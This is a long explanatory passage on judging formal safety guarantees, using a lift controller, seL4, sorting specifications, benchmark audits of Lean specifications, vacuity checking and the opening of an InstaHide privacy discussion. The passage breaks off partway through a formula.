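# How to tell sound formal safety guarantees from pseudo-rigorous ones

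## What a formal safety guarantee consists of

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated safety property under stated assumptions. The system may be a program, a chip, a cryptographic protocol or a trained neural network. The property may be that a program never reads memory it is not permitted to access, or that an aircraft controller never commands a turn beyond a set angle. Computer scientists call the practice of producing such proofs formal verification. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare laid its foundations in the late 1960s with methods for reasoning about programs step by step. For decades, it took so much effort that it was confined to small, critical pieces of software.

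AI has made proofs easier to write. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof that AI agents wrote about the messaging software Signal. As proofs take less work, more companies and researchers can announce guarantees, and some of these announcements only look like guarantees. They may use undefined symbols, or rest on a theorem that holds for every system, safe or not. A reader can catch much of this without following the proof, because every guarantee has the same few parts.

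### The general form

A complete guarantee states that, in formal model M and under assumptions A, system S satisfies property P. For example, S could be the program that controls a lift whose owner wants the doors to stay shut while the lift moves.

The formal model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about. For the lift, M has a door, which is either shut or open, and a motor, which is either off or on. When the power comes on, the door is shut and the motor is off. The controller has four commands:

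- Close shuts the door.
- Open opens the door, and the controller obeys it only when the motor is off.
- Start switches the motor on, and the controller obeys it only when the door is shut.
- Stop switches the motor off.

The specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Here the specification P is that the controller can never reach a state in which the motor is on while the door is open. The proof is by induction. The starting state is safe, meaning that the motor is off or the door is shut. From any safe state, each command leads to another safe state. Close leaves the door shut, and Stop leaves the motor off. Open works only when the motor is off and leaves it off, and Start works only when the door is shut and leaves it shut. P therefore holds for command sequences of any length.

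The assumptions A connect this logic to a real shaft and cabin: the door sensor is right when it reports "shut", nobody forces the door by hand, and the cabin moves only when the motor is on. The last assumption is easy to overlook because P is about the motor, while the owner cares about movement. If the brake slips, the cabin can drift with its doors open while P remains true. Such a difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted is called a specification gap. Other assumptions are unlisted because they are built into the model. For example, the door in M is always either shut or open, while a real door takes seconds to close.

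The trusted base is everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved correct. For the lift, it includes the sensor, the brake, the processor and the compiler (the program that translates the controller's source code into machine instructions). It also includes the translation of the controller into M. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on using AI to discover algorithms, states that if even one formal definition paraphrases a paper instead of transcribing the code, the proof has no bearing on the code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line into a proof language. The agents ran each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. Agreement on that many inputs is good evidence, but not proof, that the copy is faithful.

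Many guarantees are probabilistic and have the form "in model M, under assumptions A, system S satisfies P with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ (delta) is a small number that bounds the chance of failure. Suppose the lift has two door sensors, Start requires both to report "shut", and each is wrong on a given trip with probability at most q. If the sensors fail independently, both are wrong on one trip with probability at most q², and the chance of this happening at least once in n trips is at most nq². With q at one in 100,000 and a million trips, δ is one in 10,000. This figure depends heavily on independence. If one corroded connector can disable both sensors together, the same calculation gives only a bound of nq, which is 10 and therefore uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1.

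### What a proof adds to testing

A proof covers every case in the model, while a test runs the system on only one. With four commands there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 commands, so a tester can try only a sample of them. Suppose the real controller counts its trips in a 16-bit counter, and a programming error makes Start skip the door check whenever the counter returns to zero, once in 65,536 trips. A tester who runs 10,000 trips will probably miss the error. Someone who attempts the proof will get stuck at Start, because nothing in the program ensures that the door is shut on that path.

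This holds only if the model includes the counter. The four-command model above leaves it out, so the proof about that model succeeds even though the lift still has the fault. Testing has an advantage here because it runs the real program with the real sensor and brake, including anything the modeller forgot.

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, give some direct evidence of what proofs achieve in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes the results of researchers who tested several C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and as of early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no wrongly translated code.

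### Three kinds of guarantee

*Machine-checked program proofs* depend on a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and this software checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the landmark results CompCert and Georges Gonthier's Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about 60,000 lines long. Because the part of the assistant that checks proofs is small, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it, although de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges faults in Lean's checker. Careful papers list the software their proofs rely on. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) lists the Lean checker, Lean's compiler and runtime,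 a C compiler and an arithmetic library, and explains that the last few are included because part of the computation bypasses the checker.

*Cryptographic reductions* show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. The proof turns any attacker who breaks the scheme within a certain time and with a certain probability into a method that solves the problem with a comparable time and probability. If nobody can solve the problem that fast, no such attacker exists. The problem's hardness is therefore part of A, and confidence in it usually comes from years of failed attempts to solve the problem. A reduction applies to a scheme on paper, and the program people install may differ from it. Chaudhuri and colleagues closed much of that gap for Signal by proving properties such as forward secrecy (a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's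 messages) about the compiled code.

*Statistical bounds* draw a conclusion from a sample. Suppose an inspector watches n independent trips of the lift and sees no fault. If the true fault rate were p or more, the chance of n clean trips would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no larger than e^(−pn). Setting e^(−pn) equal to δ and solving for p shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the fault rate is below ln(1/δ)/n. For 3,000 clean trips and a δ of 0.05, that is about one fault in 1,000 trips. The 95% confidence describes the inspector's method, which over many inspections will give a false bound at most one time in 20. Bounds like this are common in machine learning, and all of them hold only if future cases come from the same source as the sample.

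One paper can mix these kinds, so readers need to know which treatment each result received. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memory of AI agents, makes this clear in an appendix. Its main guarantee for a single user was checked in Lean, but its probability bounds and the version with many users were not.

### seL4 as a standard of comparison

The seL4 kernel has perhaps the best-stated guarantee in computing. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, and seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved everything they could out of that part. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

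The team used refinement. A detailed description of a system refines a more abstract one if every step in the detailed description corresponds to a step the abstract one permits. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each system call does, and a second, executable specification with the data structures and algorithms filled in. They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, so a large class of properties proved for that short specification also holds for the code. The proof lets user programs change any memory they can access in any way, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop.

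Klein and colleagues listed their assumptions directly below the theorems. They assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, the cache management, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also raised and conceded the objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is a third the size of the code when both are written in the same notation, is easier to reason about, and excludes whole classes of error.

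Later work shortened the list. On some processors, separate tools now prove that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. The current list, in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm processors), correct hardware, cache management and the start-up code. Devices that write to memory directly must also be absent or well behaved. Another entry concerns the kernel's own use of virtual memory. The proof assistant does not force this part of the argument to be complete, and the project tells readers "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

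The project also states which properties it has not proved. Under the confidentiality theorem, one program cannot learn another's secrets without permission, but the theorem covers only the channels in the hardware model, and the seL4 Foundation states that the model does not capture them all. The main omission is timing, because a program may infer a secret from how long an operation takes. NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the work began, put that exclusion on the same slide as the theorem. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the proofs apply to a single processor core and do not hold if the hardware is faulty or physically disturbed. He also points out that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal.

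What has been proved about seL4 depends on the processor and the settings. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, *Frequently Asked Questions* and *Development Roadmap*, and on announcements by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for common operations.

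| Configuration | Proved by December 2026 | Open or in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (reference board) | Functional correctness down to the compiled program, integrity, confidentiality, system set-up | Timing channels, start-up code |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness of the C code, integrity, confidentiality (August 2026) | System set-up |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness down to the compiled program, integrity, confidentiality | Fast path |
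| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness of the C code, without the fast path | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Version with strict time budgets for tasks | Functional correctness on RISC-V (June 2026) | The same proof on 64-bit Arm |
| Several cores, one kernel on each | None complete | Project due to finish in late 2028 |

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users that downloading seL4 does not by itself give them a verified kernel.

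The published assumptions have also been a useful guide to where faults lie. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced repairs to two faults that affected verified configurations. One, in cache maintenance, could crash the system. The other let one program overwrite another's register value when the processor switched between them. Klein and colleagues had listed both cache management and the saving of registers as unproved in 2009. Over the same period, the seL4 Foundation counts no functional-correctness defects in the verified code. This is the project's own count, but the code and proofs are public, and the project publishes its failures in the unproved parts alongside the count. It still runs hundreds of tests on every change, partly to test the unproved code and partly to check whether the specification describes what developers intended.

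### Four verdicts

A reviewer who has examined the parts of a guarantee can reach one of four verdicts. A guarantee is *sound and useful* if the theorem is true, the assumptions are reasonable for the system in use, and the property matters to the people relying on it. The lift proof is sound and useful in a building where engineers inspect the brake and the sensors.

A guarantee is *sound but narrow* if everything it states is true but it leaves out much of what matters. The x86 proof of seL4 is excellent, but it does not prove that secrets stay secret, so it is too narrow for a customer who needs that property. The verdict depends on the use, and the same proof can be sufficient for a customer with other needs.

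A *mistaken* guarantee makes a definite claim that is false, or rests on a proof that fails. If the maker of the lift with the faulty counter announces that Start always checks the door, that guarantee is mistaken, and a reviewer can refute it by pointing to trip 65,536. A headline claim, meaning the guarantee as announced in a title or press release, can be mistaken even when the theorem behind it is true. For example, "the doors can never be open while the cabin moves" is false of a lift whose brake slips, even if a theorem about its motor is true.

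A guarantee is *pseudo-rigorous* when its terms are too poorly defined for it to make a definite claim about the system. Suppose a brochure promises that Σ(x) ≥ τ in every operating state x, where Σ is the lift's "safety integrity function" and τ its "critical threshold", but defines neither. No accident could contradict this, because the maker could always choose a Σ that was high enough at the time. Read strictly, the brochure claims only that some function and some number satisfy the inequality. This is true of any lift, however unsafe, because a function that equals τ everywhere satisfies it. The first three verdicts all require a definite statement that is true or false of the lift and that a counterexample could in principle refute. If the maker later defines Σ and τ, the claim becomes definite and one of those verdicts applies. The verdict of pseudo-rigour is about the text, not about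 anyone's honesty. Actual cases are often less clear than this one, since a half-defined term may still rule out a little.

Checking the proof comes late in the review, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worth little. The point has become more pressing now that AI systems write specifications too: *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) notes that, when they do, acceptance by the proof checker does not establish that the intended claim survived. The checks therefore run in this order:

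1. Compare the announced claim with the specification.
2. Test whether the definitions rule anything out.
3. List the assumptions about the world and the attacker.
4. Trace where the numbers come from.
5. Judge new terms and notation.
6. Check the proof.
7. Find the line between proved and unproved code.

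## Comparing the announced claim with the specification

The first check needs careful reading but little mathematics. The reviewer finds the theorem behind the announcement and rewrites it as one plain sentence, keeping every "for all" and every "if". The reviewer then compares the headline claim with that sentence and marks each word the theorem does not support, to locate the specification gap.

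Suppose a company announces "a verified routine that sorts any list", and has proved that for every finite list of integers, if the routine returns a list, no element of the returned list is larger than the one after it. The theorem doesn't support "any", because it covers only integers and a customer may want to sort names. It doesn't fully support "sorts" either. It applies only if the routine returns something, so a routine that runs forever satisfies it. Computer scientists call such a result partial correctness, while total correctness also requires that the program always finishes. More seriously, the theorem doesn't require the returned list to be a rearrangement of the original, which is also part of what sorting means.

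### A sorting routine that returns nothing

The specification requires that the output list y satisfy yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every position i except the last. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can meet this requirement by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so the proof holds for every input, but a shop that ran its orders through this program would lose all of them.

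The missing condition is that y must be a rearrangement of x, meaning that every integer occurs in y exactly as often as in x. Given the input 3, 1, 2, the empty list now fails, because 3 occurs once in x and never in y. A program that returns 0, 0, 0 fails too. If the condition required only that the same values occur in both lists, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and drop one of the 2s. With exact counts, each input has only one permitted output, since the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in x, then the next smallest, and so on. Any program that meets both conditions and always finishes therefore sorts lists of integers correctly.

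People have been leaving this condition out for half a century. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) includes an appendix, written with Lawrence Yelowitz, on mistakes in published examples of careful programming. Several authors had specified only that a sorting program's output be in order, so a program that fills the array with zeros would satisfy the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz accepted separate proofs of the order and the rearrangement, as long as the paper states that order is only part of the specification. One of the mistakes was Gerhart's own, in a proof of a program for magic squares, which are grids of the numbers from 1 to N² whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification required equal sums but didn't require the numbers from 1 to N², so a grid of zeros satisfied it. The proof needed some hard number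 theory, and she had become so absorbed in it that she forgot the other requirement.

### A misstated theorem about Fermat's equation

A specification can also be too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example in two lines of Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 fixes it.

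Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, but it will accept no proof of it, so an author who attempts the proof should discover the mistake. The weak sorting specification gives no such signal, because its proof succeeds. Attempting a proof thus tends to expose a specification that is too strong and to hide one that is too weak. (The next check deals with a related trap, theorems that are true only because nothing can meet their conditions.)

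A Lean user can spot the zero at a glance, but other statements take far longer to read because a reader has to check every definition they depend on. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematical library. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. He has a point, because the classification lists every finite simple group, so a wrong definition of a listed group would probably leave a real group off the list and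 make the statement false. But a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, since it would only make the theorem easier to prove.

### How common specification gaps are

The most detailed count comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. AI agents read the English, wrote their own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If they could not, they had to argue which of the two was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the English. The audit judged 80 of the 161 references faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding, accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark. The verdicts came from runs with Claude Opus 4.6, but in nearly all the same cases at least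 one of two other models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, also judged the reference faulty.

The table gives the kinds of fault that Sosso and colleagues report. Five references have two faults each, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Fault | References | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The midpoint between the extremes instead of the median |
| "And" in place of "if" | 15 | "The list is non-empty and the output is its maximum", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty |
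| Missing requirement or special case | 12 | No clause for an empty list |
| Missing brackets | 12 | "(If A then B) and C" becomes "if A then (B and C)", so C lapses whenever A is false |
| "For all" over impossible inputs | 7 | An output of length n for every integer n, including negative ones |
| Surprises in Lean's arithmetic, lists and types | 11 | For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 |
| A clause that is trivially true | 5 | "Some set has no elements", which the empty set always satisfies |
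| Extra requirement | 2 | A demand that the description never made |

Many of these faults are slips in writing Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task, which is encouraging because software can look for such slips. Proving a program correct was a poor way to find the faults, since agents running Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references. They succeeded more often when the type of fault suggested a weakened specification, on 13 of 17 such entries compared with 21 of the other 64 faulty entries. These add up to 81 because they include one more entry, which had a sound reference but a faulty supporting definition.

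The figure of one half for faulty specifications can't be generalized to all published guarantees, because CLEVER consists of short exercises and the count depends on how hard people look. An earlier study that tested the specifications on generated examples had flagged only 18 of the same 161 entries. Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark whose makers reviewed the specifications themselves and judged roughly 10% to be too weak and another 17% or so to be bad translations of the task. For 13 more CLEVER entries, the agents' specification and the reference differed, but both were reasonable readings of the English. Descriptions often leave such choices open. One, for example, requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

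In other cases the specification may be fine but specify something other than the announced claim. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that, of 290 theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so the mistake is the reader's if they take "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean". Buzzard notes that for many of the other papers, nobody has yet systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper's, though he has no reason to expect a mismatch. A later check covers whether the Lean proofs themselves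 can be trusted.

A specification may also fail to rule out a program's bugs if an AI system writes it with the program in view. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had language models write each specification from a requirement in English and a C program. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 did not meet their requirements. Some of these passed verification, either because the model's specification was too weak to expose the bug or because it described the bug as intended behaviour. Similarly, a specification based on the lift controller with the faulty counter could permit Start to skip the door check every 65,536 trips, and the proof would succeed. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the specification came from the requirement or from the code.

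Models have become much better at writing specifications from English. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on the 164 problems of HumanEval, the source of CLEVER's problems. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced acceptable specifications for 28%. Sosso and colleagues report that agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification, in at least one attempt, for 98.8% of CLEVER's entries. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues gave credit only when a model also proved that its specification accepted the test cases, while in the CLEVER audit the agents judged validity themselves and the researchers inspected their work.

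### Naur's text formatter

Sometimes the announced claim and the specification differ because the English requirement was defective before anyone wrote a formula. The classic case is a short program for breaking text into lines. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, used it in *Programming by action clusters* (1969) to demonstrate a method of building programs systematically, and gave an informal proof that it was correct. The input is a text whose words are separated by blanks or newlines. The program may break lines only where the text has a blank or a newline, and it must fill each line as far as possible without exceeding MAXPOS characters.

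In 1970 Burt Leavenworth reviewed the article and reported a fault in the program. The next year Ralph London found several more and published a corrected program with a proof. *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) then reported faults that Leavenworth and London had both missed. Gerhart lists the main ones. The program has no explicit provision for stopping. If it does stop, it loses the last word unless a blank or newline follows it, and it can print stray blanks and line breaks at the beginning. A test on one short sentence could have exposed the lost word.

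The requirement had faults as well. It did not specify what should happen to a word longer than MAXPOS, whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, or how the text should end. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a replacement about four times as long. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, later checked it against his list of seven common faults in specifications. According to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of his paper, he considered the replacement as careful as any specification in English but still found six of the seven faults in it.

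Meyer wrote the requirement in mathematics and then translated the result back into English, a method he describes in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018). The mathematics made one omission obvious. No output can satisfy the requirement if the text contains a word longer than MAXPOS, so the specification has to state what the program does in that case. The new English version was half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. Its two main conditions are that any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters include a newline, and that the number of newlines is as small as possible.

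Even this version differs slightly from Naur's. With a MAXPOS of 6, the text "aa bb cc" needs two lines, and the break can fall after "aa" or after "bb". Both layouts use one newline, so Meyer's conditions permit either. Naur's rule that each line be filled as far as possible seems to permit only the break after "bb", because "bb" fits on the first line. Neither rule is wrong, but a program proved correct against Meyer's version could produce a layout that a reader of Naur's would call a bug.

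### Trying to satisfy the specification with a bad program

To find gaps in a specification, Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended an "absurd program test," in which the reviewer looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from the author's intended solution. If that program obviously fails to do the job, the specification is too weak. For example, one published specification for searching a table required, in effect, that either the program return a position where the key is stored or the key be absent from the table. A program can satisfy this by writing the key into the first position and returning that position. The specification did not require the search to leave the table unchanged, because its author had taken that for granted.

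*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an automated version of this test that needs only examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A good specification accepts each example and rejects it when the output is changed to a wrong one. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification requires that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the automated test showed that an empty list satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring every element that occurs in both lists to appear in the result.

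This test can only catch mistakes that a person or program has tried. Yang and colleagues altered operators in correct programs to produce ten wrong outputs for each problem, but a specification that rejects all ten may still accept an eleventh. Lahiri notes that the altered outputs should resemble the errors that people and AI systems make, which is hard to arrange. Also, if a model cannot prove that a specification accepts a correct output, the specification may be wrong or the model may just be bad at writing proofs.

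### Proving small consequences

The reviewer can also try to prove a few simple facts that should follow from the specification. A sorting routine's output, for example, has the same length as its input, and a list already in order comes back unchanged. Neither fact follows from "the output is in order", so trying to prove them would reveal the missing condition even if nobody had thought of the empty list.

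A wrong definition can pass such a test, as an example in Gerhart shows. Proofs about sorting often use three facts about rearrangements: every list is a rearrangement of itself, swapping two elements of a list gives a rearrangement of it, and if A is a rearrangement of B and B of C, then A is a rearrangement of C. If someone wrongly defines a rearrangement as any list of numbers with the same sum, all three facts still hold, even though 1, 3 then counts as a rearrangement of 2, 2. A useful set of small theorems therefore needs some negative ones, such as "1, 3 is not a rearrangement of 2, 2".

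### Translating the specification back without seeing the requirement

Meyer translated the text into mathematics and back himself, knowing what it was supposed to mean. A translator who has just read "sort a list" may see sorting in the formula even if it isn't there. Amster and colleagues built a tool, claimcheck, that avoids this by dividing the work between two language models. The first reads only the formal text and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second, which doesn't see the formal text, checks whether this description means the same as the original requirement.

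In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the sensible-looking specification drops the last element instead. The first model output the description "the result contains all elements except the last", and the second model detected that the wrong end was missing. A program that removed the wrong element had passed verification against this specification.

To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, written in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier). In 1,380 pairs the two sides disagree, mostly because someone altered one of them, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. A tool could score well just by detecting edited texts, so the benchmark also includes 1,029 formal texts rewritten without changing their meaning, which a tool has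 to accept.

The score in the next table is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. Guessing would score about 50. In the "single model" rows, one model receives both the requirement and the formal text. The hints list harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for, and claimcheck's second model also receives them.

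| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single model with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, second model also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the requirement from the first model helps claimcheck catch faults. When the researchers revealed it, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But most of claimcheck's advantage over the single model with hints comes from raising fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model with hints. Missing a fault in a safety guarantee is worse than raising a false alarm, so a reviewer might reasonably run both.

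The advantage also depends on the models. The main results used Claude Haiku 4.5 to translate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single call with hints did about as well as the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal text. The benchmark also has weaknesses, which its makers acknowledge. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than four-fifths of the faulty statements are plain negations, the easiest fault to notice. Every specification is short enough to read in one go, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

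None of these methods can settle what an ambiguous requirement was supposed to mean. Lahiri argues that only the user can, and describes a tool, TiCoder, that has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a concrete case. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, the user might see 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 and be asked whether the result should be 2, 2. Answering "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a small controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used the tool. A reviewer and a customer could use the same kind of question when reading a guarantee together, since a customer who cannot read the theorem can still tell whether 2, 2 is the right answer.

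## Testing whether the definitions rule anything out

Once the reviewer knows what the theorem states, they can examine the definitions it uses. A definition cannot be false, because it only fixes how its author will use a word. If a lift maker defines a "safe" lift as one with green doors, its proof that all its lifts are safe may be flawless. This is a specification gap, which the previous check catches. But a definition can also be empty, meaning that it does not distinguish any system from any other, so a proof that a lift satisfies it gives a buyer no reason to prefer that lift to another.

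A reviewer can test whether a definition rules anything out by asking the author for one system that meets it, one that fails it, and an observation that would distinguish them. The lift property described earlier passes this test. The four-command controller never runs the motor with the door open, the controller with the faulty counter can do so on trip 65,536, and anyone watching the motor and the door can see the difference. If the proof is right and the model is faithful, the first controller will never break the rule, but some other system must be able to break it for the definition to rule anything out.

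Definitions can fail this test in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | "The lift has full door integrity", with no account of door integrity | The author can name examples, but nobody can check them |
| Circular definition | "Safe" means "accepted by the safety filter" | The author can name an accepted and a rejected case, but only the filter's verdict separates them |
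| Everything satisfies it | "Some safety score of the lift reaches some threshold", as in the brochure that promised Σ(x) ≥ τ | No system fails |
| Nothing satisfies it | "The lift works correctly whatever happens to it" | No system passes |

Circular definitions are the easiest to miss, because the author can supply both an example that meets the definition and one that fails it. Suppose a company defines a chatbot answer as safe if its filter accepts it, releases only accepted answers, and proves that every released answer is safe. The proof relies only on answers passing through the filter, so it would still succeed if the filter accepted a fatal drug dose. The definition of safety therefore has to depend on something people can observe without the filter, such as a pharmacist's judgement of the dose. "Every released answer passed our filter" is still a reasonable guarantee if the company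 describes it that way, and it is useful to an engineer who worries that some answers bypass the filter.

### Theorems whose conditions nothing can meet

A definition that nothing satisfies is especially harmful when it is the condition of a theorem. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if A is never true, the implication holds whatever B is. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true.

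Suppose a standard for lifts requires the door to be open whenever the motor is off, so that nobody gets trapped in a stationary cabin, and shut when the power comes on, so that nobody steps into an empty shaft. Each rule is sensible, but the motor is off when the power comes on, so the door would have to be both open and shut at that moment, and no lift can meet the standard. A proof assistant will therefore accept a proof that every lift that meets the standard is free of accidents, and also a proof that every lift that meets it has an accident on its first trip.

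One way to check whether the conditions contradict each other is to try to prove the opposite conclusion, or an absurdity such as 0 = 1, from them. A proof would show that they do, but failing to find one shows little, because contradictions can be hard to find. A better check is to describe one system and prove that it meets every condition, which shows that the conditions are consistent. The example should resemble the real system, because a lift with no motor can meet a long list of safety conditions without showing that a working lift could.

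### Vacuity detection in model checking

Model checking, a method common in chip design, uses software to explore every reachable state of a finite model and determine whether a specification holds. If it doesn't, the software can usually print a run of the system that violates it, which engineers can study. If it does, they may see only the word "passed", which doesn't show whether the specification held only trivially.

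For example, the lift's owner might install an alarm and require that whenever the motor is on while the door is open, the alarm eventually sounds. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

G((on ∧ open) → F alarm),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The four-command controller passes even if nobody has connected the alarm, because its motor never runs with the door open. To expose the empty pass, replace "alarm" with "false". The formula now requires something impossible to happen whenever the motor runs with the door open, which amounts to requiring that the motor never does so. The controller passes this stricter specification too, so the alarm played no part in the original pass.

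Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment of such passes in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to a richer temporal logic. In their account, a part of a formula is irrelevant if replacing it with any other formula would not change the result. Engineers can't try every replacement, but if the part occurs only once, they need to try only the one that makes the specification hardest to satisfy, because a system that passes that version passes all the others. That replacement is "false" for the conclusion of an "if" statement and "true" for its condition.

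The IBM team reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings. Later, however, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cited studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, noted that users find some results highly informative and others meaningless. The lift alarm is a sensible backup for a state that the controller prevents, so its owner should expect a vacuous pass. But the pass is no evidence that the alarm works, and the owner will need the alarm if a fault outside the model starts the motor with the door open.

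*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, describes vacuity checking as ensuring that every part of the specification contributed to the pass. This doesn't ensure that the specification has enough parts. With the weak sorting specification, which required only that the output be in order, vacuity checking would expose the program that returns an empty list, because that list has no neighbouring elements to compare. It would miss the program that returns 0, 0, 0, because its neighbouring elements are compared and are in order.

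### InstaHide and the missing definition of privacy

InstaHide, a method for training neural networks on private images, is the subject of a well-documented dispute over a missing definition. Several hospitals, for example, might want to train one model on all their scans, but privacy law forbids pooling them. Cryptographic methods allow such training but make it far slower, and differential privacy, which adds calculated amounts of noise, reduces accuracy. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed disguising the images and then training on them in the ordinary way.

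In the version they considered more secure, they mix a private image with a second private image and k − 2 images from a large public collection, using random weights that add up to 1. They then multiply every pixel value by either 1 or −1 at random. The encoded image is

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ),

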